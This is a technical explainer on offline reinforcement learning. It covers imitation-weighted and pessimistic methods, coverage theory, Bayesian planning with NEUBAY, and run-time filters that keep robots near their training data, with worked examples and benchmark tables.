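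Finally, IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each the weight exp(β(Q − V)). In the ideal case, this multiplies each action's original probability by its weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.3, the tunnel's probability rises from 1% to 16%, and with β = 1 it rises to 99%. The policy is a neural network, so it can still output an unrecorded action, even though training never evaluated one.

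### Adding an imitation term

TD3+BC makes the smallest change. It takes TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and adds a term that rewards imitation (*behaviour cloning*). The policy μ minimises

−α · average Q(s, μ(s)) / C + average ‖μ(s) − a‖²

where a is the recorded action and C is the average size of the value estimates. Dividing by C means that multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the balance between the two terms. Here a *larger* α means a weaker constraint, the reverse of CQL. According to *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), TD3+BC matched the best methods of its time with less than half the computation.

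*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) proves that, for a fixed value function, the squared-distance imitation term pulls the policy towards the average of the recorded actions in each state. If half the drivers swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, the average action is to drive straight into it. The term can therefore favour an action that is missing from the data, even though the method is meant to restrict the policy to recorded actions.

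### Building a better run from recorded pieces

A policy that uses only recorded steps can still outperform every recorded run. Researchers call this *stitching*. Suppose a van driver has made three trips from a depot to a customer:

| Trip | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes to a junction | 50 minutes to the customer | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 40 minutes to the same junction | 15 minutes to the customer | 55 minutes |
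| 3 | Direct road | None | 30 minutes |

The first part of trip 1 followed by the second part of trip 2 takes 25 minutes. The Bellman update finds this route because it values the junction by the best recorded route onward. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions converges to the best policy that the recorded steps allow. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

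Some simpler methods evaluate the behaviour policy and then improve on it once. They estimate the time from the junction as the *average* over the ways onward, which is 32.5 minutes. The route through the junction therefore appears to take 42.5 minutes, and the improved policy takes the direct road. Kostrikov and colleagues found that these methods worked well on the simpler robot tasks but very poorly on datasets that require stitching.

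Stitching two runs together requires a state that both share. If states never recur exactly, the network has to treat similar ones as interchangeable, and they may not be. For example, if the driver had a permit for the short road on trip 2 and the records omit permits, a driver without one can't take the stitched route. The 15 minutes may also have been luck. One record of a step is enough to know its result if that result never varies, but when results are random, an exact estimate may need unlimited data.

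The constraint itself can also prevent stitching. If 99% of drivers take the slow road from the junction, a rule that matches how often they chose each road will send most vans that way too.

### Recent comparisons

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change which action the Bellman update evaluates. Their method trains two value functions and forms a cautious estimate from their average and their disagreement:

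Q_low = ½(Q₁ + Q₂) − ½λ|Q₁ − Q₂|

It then moves the policy's proposed action a short distance in the direction that raises Q_low fastest, and uses the resulting action in the update. The distance shrinks to zero during training. The method can be added to others, and the paper reports tests with TD3+BC and with Diffusion-QL, whose policy is a more flexible generative model.

The table shows averages of the paper's scores for individual datasets. NeoRL-2 is a benchmark with realistic complications such as delays. Given a target return, Decision Transformer imitates recorded runs without using the Bellman update.

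| Method | Walking, running and hopping (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6) | NeoRL-2 (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 18.7 | – |
| CQL | 73.3 | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| TD3+BC | 75.2 | 27.3 | 64.1 |
| IQL | 77.0 | 63.0 | – |
| TD3+BC with auxiliary policy | 78.1 | 73.9 | 66.5 |
| Diffusion-QL | 87.9 | 69.6 | – |
| Diffusion-QL with auxiliary policy | 90.1 | 79.7 | – |

The methods differ most in AntMaze, where many datasets require stitching. Decision Transformer scored zero on all four medium and large mazes. TD3+BC did little better there, but the auxiliary policy raised TD3+BC's average over all six datasets from 27.3 to 73.9.

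The comparison of CQL with TD3+BC is less reliable. Their scores are identical to the decimal on four of the nine movement datasets, which suggests a copying error. CQL's low average on NeoRL-2 comes from one task, simulated blood-sugar control, where it scored 11 and TD3+BC scored 74. On the other six tasks, CQL was slightly ahead.

Zhang and colleagues also compared estimated values with real returns. On one running dataset, the average error was 133 for TD3+BC, 36 for CQL and 17 with the auxiliary policy. But more accurate estimates do not always mean better behaviour. On one of the largest mazes, CQL and the auxiliary policy had similar errors (66 and 64), but CQL scored 16 and the auxiliary policy scored 65.

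Choi and colleagues asked whether a policy should move away from the data in one large step or several small ones. Their method trains a sequence of policies on the same value function. The first stays close to the recorded actions, as in TD3+BC, and each later one stays close to the policy before it. They varied the total step size T, which is half of TD3+BC's α, on nine movement datasets.

| Total step size T | TD3+BC (one step) | Four steps |
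|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

One step works nearly as well as four when T is small, but four steps work well across a much wider range of settings. It is less clear why. With four steps, the first policy uses only a quarter of T, and the Bellman update takes its actions from this cautious policy. In a separate test, anchoring the later policies to the first one instead of to their predecessors made little difference on average, but the effect on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 25 points for re-anchoring to a loss of 33.

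In a chain of policies, the last one typically ended up further from the recorded actions than the first. An agent can therefore be less cautious in how it acts than in how it learns its value estimates.

### Choosing the strength when nothing may be tried

Each of these methods has a setting that determines how far the agent may depart from the data. As with world models, designers are supposed to choose this setting without testing policies in the real environment.

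The theory is little help in choosing how tight to make the constraint, as SPIBB's 33 million records show. A designer also can't just pick the setting with the highest predicted value, because loosening the constraint lets in errors that inflate the predictions.

Another option is to estimate a new policy's return by reweighting the recorded runs in which the old policy acted the same way. Laroche and colleagues point out that the data needed can grow exponentially with the length of a run. If the new policy takes three actions in a row that the old policy chose only 1% of the time, about one recorded run in a million will match it. The method is therefore least reliable for policies that differ most from the data, even though those policies most need checking.

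Many designers therefore use a setting that worked elsewhere. Fujimoto and colleagues used the same BCQ settings for all their tasks, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) found that a count threshold of 10 was the best compromise in its experiments. Such settings may not transfer. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ reduced IQL's total score by 16%, and that omitting reward normalisation reduced it by 17%.

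Choi and colleagues tested transfer directly by choosing T on two robots and applying it to a third. The four-step method averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8, but it scored 17 points higher than TD3+BC on the hopping robot and 9 lower on the running one. All three robots are simulations from the same benchmark, so this is an easier test than moving from a simulator to a hospital.

When the best setting is uncertain, the results favour a constraint that is too strict over one that is too loose. TD3+BC averaged 62.6 with T = 0.1, a fifteenth of T's best value, but only 19.3 with T above 10. The strict setting did well partly because all nine datasets came from trained or partly trained policies, so even imitation earned a reasonable score. If the recorded behaviour is close to random, a strict constraint mostly reproduces it.

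## What pessimism guarantees and what performance it gives up

Most of the offline methods described so far are pessimistic. They subtract a penalty from each option's estimated value, then pick the option with the highest result. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate. The penalised estimate is a *lower confidence bound*, which the true value is unlikely to fall below.

### Maximising a lower bound

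The simplest setting is a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with a single state in which the agent chooses among several actions, or "arms", with random rewards. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the average of n independent rewards differs from the true mean by more than

b = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

with a probability of at most δ. The table uses b as the penalty, with δ = 5%.

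| Arm | Records | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| B, with more data | 25 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

A pessimistic agent chooses A when B has only four records, even though B's average is much higher. If B had the same average over 25 records, the agent would choose B. The switch happens at ten records, but someone else would have to supply the additional ones because the agent keeps choosing A until then.

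Jiang and Xie show why the rule works. Assume that every arm's true value R lies within its penalty b of the average. The chosen arm is then worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of any other arm c. That bound, in turn, is at most 2b(c) below c's true value. Therefore

R(chosen arm) ≥ R(c) − 2b(c) for every arm c

If A is the best arm, a pessimist with the original data loses at most 0.27. An agent that picks the highest average can lose up to b(A) + b(B), or 0.81, because its loss also depends on the error in B's estimate.

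The difference grows with the number of poorly recorded arms. Suppose 1,000 arms each give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and each has four records. About 62 of them will have given a reward all four times. An agent that picks the highest average will choose one of these, even if another arm has given a reward on 80% of 1,000 attempts. A pessimistic agent divides δ by the number of arms, which makes the penalty somewhat larger, because all 1,001 estimates have to be within their margins at once. The well-recorded arm then scores 0.73, and an arm with four perfect records scores −0.15.

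### From single decisions to policies

When actions affect later states, an error at any step can make a policy fail. To measure how well the data cover a policy π, Jiang and Xie use the ratio introduced earlier, here called C(π). It is large if π often takes steps that are rare in the data.

They compare two guarantees. If an algorithm simply picks the policy with the highest estimated value, π̂, its loss relative to any policy π is at most of the order of

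J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max / (1 − γ) · √( C_max · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of transitions, V_max is the largest possible return, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies that the algorithm considers. C_max is the largest coefficient of any of these policies, so the data must cover all of them, which is called *all-policy coverage*. The bound for a pessimistic algorithm is the same except that C(π) replaces C_max, so the data need to cover only the policy π used for comparison, which is called *single-policy coverage*.

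Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and each sequence of choices leads somewhere different, so there are about a million routes. No dataset can cover all of them with a coefficient below about a million, since even an equal split gives each route only a millionth of the data. But if a tenth of the recorded runs follow the best route, that route's coefficient is at most 10. The data needed for a given bound are proportional to the coefficient, so pessimism, which only needs the best route covered, takes about 100,000 times less data than a method that needs every route covered.

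The comparison policy doesn't have to be the best one. If the data cover a policy worth 80 but not the best policy, which is worth 100, the pessimistic method is still guaranteed to come close to 80. It may do better, but that isn't guaranteed.

A designer can't simply subtract the bound from each policy's estimated value, because C(π) depends on how often the policy would visit each state, and the agent doesn't know the environment well enough to calculate that. Jiang and Xie describe an algorithm that avoids calculating C(π). It keeps every value function that fits the data closely enough, scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. The cautious symbolic model is similar, since it permits only transitions that every fitting model allows. But searching through all policies for the highest score is usually impractical.

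Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a simpler method that subtracts a penalty b(s, a) at each step of the value calculation. If the penalties are large enough to cover the errors, the loss relative to a policy π is at most

2 · Σ γᵗ · (average b(s, a) at step t when following π)

MOPO's guarantee has the same form, and a single step that is rare in the data can make it much weaker. Suppose a good policy takes ten steps, each with a penalty of 0.01. Ignoring discounting, the pessimistic policy's return is at most 0.2 below the good policy's, which is twice the total penalty. If one of those steps is rare in the data and has a penalty of 0.5 instead, the limit rises to 1.18.

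### What the guarantee takes for granted

Calculating a reliable penalty for every state and action is straightforward only in special cases, such as linear models. In a linear model, the penalty depends on how far an input lies from the data and how many records there are. Suppose the warehouse robot's log contains equal numbers of runs at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. In a straight-line model, the penalty at 6 metres per second is five times the penalty at 2.

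Both penalties shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the log grows. With enough runs at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, the penalty at 6 becomes negligible, and the pessimistic agent chooses that speed, at which the robot tips over. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. Under that assumption, runs at low speeds are enough to predict what happens at high ones. So a pessimistic guarantee by itself confines an agent to actions whose value the data determine given the assumed form of the model, and these can include actions that nobody has tried.

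The guarantee for general value functions also has a less obvious requirement, *Bellman completeness*: applying a Bellman update to any function in the algorithm's set must produce another function in the set. Jiang and Xie point out that a larger set can violate this condition more than a smaller one, so switching to a bigger neural network may make things worse. Their pessimistic algorithm needs the condition only for the comparison policy, provided the set also contains the true value function of every other policy.

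Practical algorithms for neural networks usually lack these guarantees. A common shortcut calculates the penalty by treating the network's last layer as a linear model with fixed inputs. Jiang and Xie note that this invalidates the proof, because the inputs to that layer are learned.

### Why records from experts are worth more

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, study how the loss depends on the quality of the data, which they measure with C*, the coverage coefficient of the best policy. C* is 1 if an expert produced all the records, and 2 if the records show the best action half the time in every situation.

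They study decisions that depend on the situation but don't affect what happens next, such as choosing an advertisement for each visitor. With S possible situations and N records, the pessimist's loss is of the order of

√( S(C* − 1) / N ) + S/N

No algorithm can do better, apart from constants and logarithms. Without those factors, the formula gives the following losses for 100 situations.

| C* | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
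|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.030 |

A hundred times more data reduces the loss a hundredfold if the records come from an expert, but only about tenfold otherwise. The algorithm doesn't need to know C* in advance, so in theory one method can match imitation on expert data and still learn from mixed data. The tuned algorithms used in practice don't always do this, as MOPO's failure on the half-expert hopping dataset showed.

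Pessimism is not optimal in the simpler problem with only one situation. Suppose the best of several actions accounts for 60% of 1,000 records. An agent that ignores the rewards and copies the most common action will choose wrongly less than once in 500 million times, while the pessimistic rule is only guaranteed to keep its loss to the order of 0.04. But copying the majority works only if the best action is the most common one, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule cannot be optimal across all values of C* unless it is told which case applies.

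Long-running tasks are harder, and the theory for them is less complete. For a problem with 25 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and an acceptable loss of 10 on a scale of 0 to 100, the pessimistic algorithm's guarantee requires about 5 billion records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's lower bound shows only that every algorithm needs at least about 300,000. The true requirement could be anywhere in between.

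### Other rules can be just as good in the worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the idea that pessimism is the best rule for a fixed dataset. They study bandit algorithms that pick the arm with the highest

average reward + α/√n

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 makes it pick the highest average. A rule is *minimax optimal* if no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. Xiao and colleagues prove that all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too far from zero.

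This is because the arm with the fewest records determines the worst case. In the earlier example, arm A has 100 records and arm B has four. A pessimist picks A, while an optimist and an agent that trusts averages both pick B. If A is really worth 0.6, the pessimist loses 0.35 when B is worth 0.95, and the other two lose 0.35 when B is worth 0.25. Four records are too few to rule out either value of B with much confidence.

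Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is best for every problem. For any rule, there is a problem where some other minimax-optimal rule has a smaller loss, and the ratio between the losses grows without limit as data accumulate. In the problems that the proof constructs, the two arms differ by at least half of the reward scale, so with plenty of data both rules almost always choose correctly, and both losses are tiny even though their ratio is large.

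A pessimistic rule does well if at least one good arm has many records, while an optimistic rule needs many records of every bad arm, because a bad arm with little data can look attractive. To compare how often these conditions hold, suppose someone picks half of the arms at random and records them very often, and records each of the others once. The optimistic rule then has the better guarantee only if the frequently recorded arms are exactly the worst ones. The chance of that is one in two with two arms and one in 252 with ten. In simulations, the share of problems in which pessimism was the best rule likewise approached 100% quickly as the number of arms grew.

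The two papers reach different conclusions because they define the worst case differently. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each arm and let any arm be the best, while Rashidinejad and colleagues set an upper limit on C*. In the example with 104 records, C* is 1.04 if A is the best arm and 26 if B is. A low limit therefore excludes the problems in which pessimistic methods do badly. The case for pessimism assumes that whoever produced the data chose good actions reasonably often, which is plausible for experienced doctors but not for a program that acted at random in a large environment.

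Xiao and colleagues do find a criterion that favours pessimism. They divide the loss in each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value from the data. Of the three rules, only pessimism is nearly optimal on this scale. But the scale gives the most weight to problems in which the best arm has many records, where pessimism already has the advantage. They therefore present the result as describing when pessimism helps.

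The choice of rule also depends on what the designer wants to avoid. Suppose the data show that a trip by the main road is worth between 0.5 and 0.7, and a trip through the tunnel between 0.2 and 1. The main road has the better worst-case *return*, 0.5 against 0.2. *Regret* is the gap in value between the chosen option and the best one. Its worst case is 0.5 for both routes, because the tunnel might be worth 1 when the main road is worth 0.5, or 0.2 when the main road is worth 0.7. Choosing by a coin toss halves the worst-case regret to 0.25. Jiang and Xie use a similar bandit to draw this distinction, and they also describe a compromise that maximises the worst-case improvement over a reference policy. The result is never worse than the reference policy as long as the true environment is among the models the algorithm considers, which is useful for a company that already has a working system.

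### Excluding an action means assuming the worst about it

Some methods don't subtract anything and just leave unrecorded actions out of the Bellman update. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, prove that this is pessimism too. They start from the restricted update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ that the dataset contains in s′

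and show that it gives the same result as planning for the worst environment in a particular set. Every environment in the set agrees with the data on recorded state-action pairs. Any unrecorded action leads to an artificial state that the agent can never leave. The rewards for that action and in that state can be anything between −r_max and r_max.

In the worst environment, an unrecorded action earns the agent −r_max at every step from then on, so its value is −r_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is −100, the lowest value that any action can have. Leaving unrecorded actions out of the maximum therefore doesn't change the result. The artificial state works like HALT in MOReL. Ni and colleagues list the idealised versions of BCQ, BEAR and IQL among the methods that follow this principle.

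The equivalence makes it easier to see how the restriction can hurt an agent whose recorded actions are all bad. Suppose every recorded action in some state leads to near-certain failure and is worth −99. An untried action might well be harmless, but the agent rates it at −100 and takes a recorded one. A doctor whose patient has failed to respond to every standard treatment would probably consider an untested one.

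A soft penalty corresponds to a milder assumption. The agent still plans for bad outcomes, but the further an environment departs from the expected one, the less it counts. In one version, the value of what follows an action is

−α ln( average of exp(−V/α) )

where V is the value of the next state. If the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20, its average value is 15. The formula gives 12.8 for α = 5. It approaches 10, the worst outcome, as α falls towards zero, and 15 as α grows. For large α, the reduction is roughly the variance of V divided by 2α, which is how Ni and colleagues connect this kind of planning to penalties on uncertainty.

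### Averaging over possible environments

If pessimism means planning for the worst environment that fits the data, the obvious alternative is to plan for the average one. A *Bayesian* agent assigns a probability to each possible environment m and maximises its average return over all of them. The two objectives are

Pessimistic: choose π to maximise the *lowest* J(π, m)

Bayesian: choose π to maximise the *average* J(π, m)

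A Bayesian agent also benefits from remembering what has happened since it started acting, because each result changes its probabilities. It can try an unfamiliar action and use the result to decide whether to repeat it.

Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-armed bandit. The dataset contains records of only one arm, which pays out half the time. They trained a set of reward models on this data. The models' predictions were close for the recorded arm but differed about ten times as much for the other. With a large enough penalty on disagreement between the models, the pessimistic agent chose the recorded arm on all 100 turns, however good the other arm was. The Bayesian agent tried the unrecorded arm before settling on one arm. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when the unrecorded arm was worse and much more when it was better.

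In a simplified calculation, trying the unrecorded arm risks a small loss for a much larger possible gain. Suppose an agent tries that arm ten times and then always picks the better arm. If the unrecorded arm pays out 10% of the time, the agent earns 46 on average over 100 turns, 4 less than the pessimist's 50. If it pays out 90% of the time, the agent averages 90, which is 40 more than the pessimist.

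Ni and colleagues also prove that there are datasets for which the best Bayesian policy beats the best pessimistic one by a definite margin. The proof constructs one from a bandit much like the one in the experiment, so it shows only that such cases exist. The construction works because a single implausible environment can ruin a worst-case guarantee but has little effect on an average.

An average is only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it. The dataset contains no evidence about the unrecorded arm, so the agent's beliefs about it come entirely from its starting assumptions. In this experiment, those beliefs came from how neural networks with different random starting points happened to extrapolate. Their predictions fell on both sides of the recorded arm's value, so the agent had a reason to experiment. It would have ignored the unrecorded arm if the predictions had all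 been too low, and started out overconfident if they had all been too high, as with the ten straight lines that all predict 60 parcels an hour.

### How NEUBAY works without a penalty

To apply the idea to robots, Ni and colleagues built an algorithm called NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian"). It trains 100 world models on the dataset and picks one at random for the whole of each imagined run. The policy is a network with memory that uses the whole history of the run, so it can learn to identify which model it is in.

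NEUBAY has no penalty, so it uses long rollouts to prevent inflated value estimates. The training target for an action is the sum of H imagined rewards plus γᴴ times the value estimate for the state where the rollout stops. If that estimate is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the error adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512 steps. Long rollouts are a different answer to the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues identified.

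Long rollouts are useful only if the model stays accurate. NEUBAY rescales the signals inside each network (*layer normalisation*), which limits how far a prediction can move in one step. Without this, the predicted states in one test diverged after about ten steps. NEUBAY also stops a rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. On most tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, whereas most earlier methods stop after 1 to 20.

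NEUBAY therefore still uses the data to decide where to trust its models. MOReL treats leaving the trusted region as a failure, so its agent learns to stay inside it. NEUBAY instead ends the simulated rollout there and uses its ordinary value estimate for the remaining return, so its agent has no particular reason to avoid unfamiliar states.

Cutting off doubtful predictions without also penalising them can do more harm than good if the threshold is too strict. On twelve walking, running and hopping datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 with the threshold at the highest disagreement in the data. The average fell to 69.6 when the threshold excluded the top 0.1% of the data, to 45.1 for the top 1% and to 22.5 for the top 10%. Stricter thresholds shortened the rollouts, and the value estimates became far too high.

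### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and compared its results with those published for pessimistic methods. The last two rows compare NEUBAY with the best competing method that uses a world model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking, running and hopping (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
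| Handling objects (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had a lower average score than the best pessimistic method on all four benchmarks, but it set new best scores on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On recordings of a walking robot moving at random, for example, it scored 34.1, up from a previous best of 27.9. Some results varied a lot between training runs. On a random hopping dataset, the average score was 24.5, with a standard deviation of 28.5.

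The type of data explains much of the pattern. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by how good the recorded behaviour was and how much variety it contained:

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Poor behaviour | 11 | 5 |
| Moderately good behaviour, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Moderately good behaviour, little variety | 15 | 3 |

An agent has more to gain from departing from the recorded behaviour when that behaviour is poor. When the records contain little variety, the models have little to learn from, and an agent without a penalty is more likely to make mistakes. On one hopping dataset with little variety, NEUBAY scored 54 without a penalty and 106 with one, while the best pessimistic method scored 111.

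Very broad data can make pessimism unnecessary. Ni and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary reinforcement learning was trained on 50 million transitions, recorded while another agent learned to play Atari games, and outperformed the policies that produced the data. This fits the theory, in which choosing the policy with the highest estimated return works when the data cover every policy.

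Adding a penalty to NEUBAY and leaving everything else the same tests more directly how much pessimism reduces performance. The next table shows the average scores for different penalty weights, excluding five datasets on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL movement | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
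| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the D4RL movement tasks, a small penalty did not lower the average score, while the largest lowered it by 23 points. Heavy penalties mainly lowered scores on datasets with poor behaviour and had little effect on those that included expert data. In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty removed most of the score. That loss can't be a general effect of pessimism, because the best pessimistic method scored far higher there than NEUBAY did without a penalty.

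The comparison also somewhat favors NEUBAY without a penalty. Ni and colleagues chose its other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment without a penalty, then kept those settings when they added one. Retuning the settings with the penalty in place might have narrowed the gap. The pessimistic methods in the main comparison also relied on tuning in the real environment.

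### When a mistake cannot be undone

The Bayesian agent in the bandit gains by trying an unrecorded action after deployment, which the restriction to recorded actions is meant to prevent. Whether that gain counts as an advantage therefore depends on whether the agent can recover from a bad result.

It is less clear how much of NEUBAY's performance on robots comes from such experiments. Ni and colleagues also trained a version without memory, which cannot adjust its behaviour to what it has just observed. It averaged 75.8 on the D4RL movement tasks, compared with 80.1 for the full version, and did slightly better on NeoRL (66.8 against 64.7). Memory was essential only in AntMaze, where the version without it scored 1.3 and the full version scored 43.2. On the movement tasks, most of the performance seems to come from what the policy learns inside the world models. But a policy trained there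 without a penalty may take actions that nobody has tried in the real world.

Mistakes have minor consequences in the benchmarks. A simulated hopping robot that falls over loses the rest of that episode's reward and starts the next one undamaged. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings where the agent can adapt during use, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

Suppose that in a different bandit, a recorded action earns 0.5 per step for 100 steps, or 50 in total. An untried action either earns 0.9 per step or destroys the robot on first use and earns nothing. The agent can't test the untried action safely, because a single failure destroys the robot. An agent that maximises its average return will still try it if it estimates the chance of destruction to be below 44%. If the designer adds a penalty of 1,000 for losing the robot, that threshold falls to 3.7%.

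A pessimist refuses an action that its dataset has no record of, even if the real chance of destruction is one in a million and the action would have nearly doubled its earnings. Unlike the Bayesian agent, it doesn't need an estimate of that chance, which the dataset can't supply.

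## What the agent does at the edge of its data

Once deployed, a policy trained to stay within its data can still encounter situations the data don't cover. Wind can push a drone off course, someone can rearrange the warehouse, or the data may cover only part of a task. The agent therefore needs a way to detect that it is leaving what its data cover, and a way to respond. It can stop, hand control to a policy its designers trust, ask a person, or explore in small steps.

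### Noticing an unfamiliar step

A *run-time filter* blocks an action just before the agent takes it if a familiarity score, such as data density or ensemble disagreement, crosses a threshold. The filter has to score the whole transition, not only the predicted state, because a world model can predict a familiar outcome for an unfamiliar action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training images never showed it entering a certain danger zone. For a drive into that zone, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. In a test where the data contained only safe drives, a filter that scored only predicted states recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Scoring the state together with the action raised this to 87%, and using ensemble disagreement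 about the transition raised it to 95%.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-back data. For a robot arm that plays Jenga, the game of pulling blocks out of a tower, they held back 30 recordings. For each recording, they found the uncertainty level that 90% of its steps stayed below, and they took the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold. With this threshold, there is at least a 90% chance that a new recording of the same kind triggers the alarm on no more than a tenth of its steps.

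This guarantee limits only false alarms. It can't limit the number of dangerous steps the filter misses, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar situations. That number depends heavily on the threshold. In the car test, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

### Why checking the next action is too late

A delivery robot is at a fork in the road. The first steps on the left road each make up 10% of its data, but that road ends in a yard where even the most common action makes up only 0.1%. Each step on the right road makes up 4%, and that road loops back on itself. A filter with a threshold of 3% permits both turns and scores the left one as more familiar. Only when the robot is in the yard does the filter reject every available action, because all of them fall below the threshold.

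Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, score an action by the least familiar step that the agent will have to take later, assuming it does its best to avoid such steps:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of ( max over t of −log P(sₜ, aₜ) )

P is the density of the data, so a high G means that the agent will end up somewhere the data covers poorly. The left turn has a G of 6.9 and the right turn 3.2. A density threshold of 3% corresponds to a G of 3.5, and the agent may only take actions that score below that, so it can only turn right. The method is named after Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system will stay near a resting point.

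An algorithm can learn G from recorded transitions with an update much like the Bellman update, except that it keeps the worst value along the path instead of adding up rewards:

G(s, a) ← max( −log P(s, a), min G(s′, a′) )

If G is correct and actions have fixed results, an agent that starts below the threshold can always find another action below it, so it never has to leave the data.

Planning further ahead with an ordinary density check doesn't solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset on which such a planner fails, even with perfect knowledge of the environment and the data's density. The sparse region begins just beyond the end of the first plan, and once the agent takes one step towards it, the dataset contains no route back.

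The agent keeps more freedom when the data include ways of recovering. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards unless corrected. The agent could remain at a high data density only in a very small region when the recorded actions were random nudges, but it could do so in most of the well-recorded region when the actions came from a noisy controller that steadied the system.

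The experiments covered three simulated tasks: moving a hopping robot to a target, landing a spacecraft, and dosing insulin for a virtual patient. A planner without constraints rarely succeeded. A density check and an ensemble check both helped, and the Lyapunov density model earned the highest reward on every task. The failure rate depended on the threshold. The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, reached the target with a medium one, and stood still with the strictest.

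The comparison used each method's best threshold, which the researchers could find only by testing in the simulator. When training G for the robot and the spacecraft, they also manually gave a low-density label to the points where an episode ended early. Some of G's advantage may come from this extra information about failures.

### Looking ahead from camera images

The Jenga filter has to work from camera images, where a density is hard to estimate. Seo and colleagues compress each image into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*, and train a world model to predict the next one. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if something has gone wrong, such as a collapsed tower. The filter then counts an unfamiliar transition as a failure too:

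margin = min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

Here u is the ensemble's uncertainty about the transition that led to z, ε is the threshold, and κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if either term is negative. Working inside the world model, a reinforcement learning algorithm learns a fallback policy that keeps the robot's lowest future margin as high as possible, and estimates what that lowest margin will be. If an action would bring the estimate close to zero or below, the filter replaces that action with the fallback policy's.

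In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Known failures and unfamiliar transitions | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| The same, with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

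Adding unfamiliar transitions to the known failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but the success rate rose by only four points because more attempts ran out of time. A cruder measure of uncertainty, which doesn't separate lack of data from chance variation, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

Seo and colleagues trained the filter for the real Jenga robot on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. They then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the full filter and in 82% with the filter for known failures only. The replays don't measure how often the robot finishes its task under supervision.

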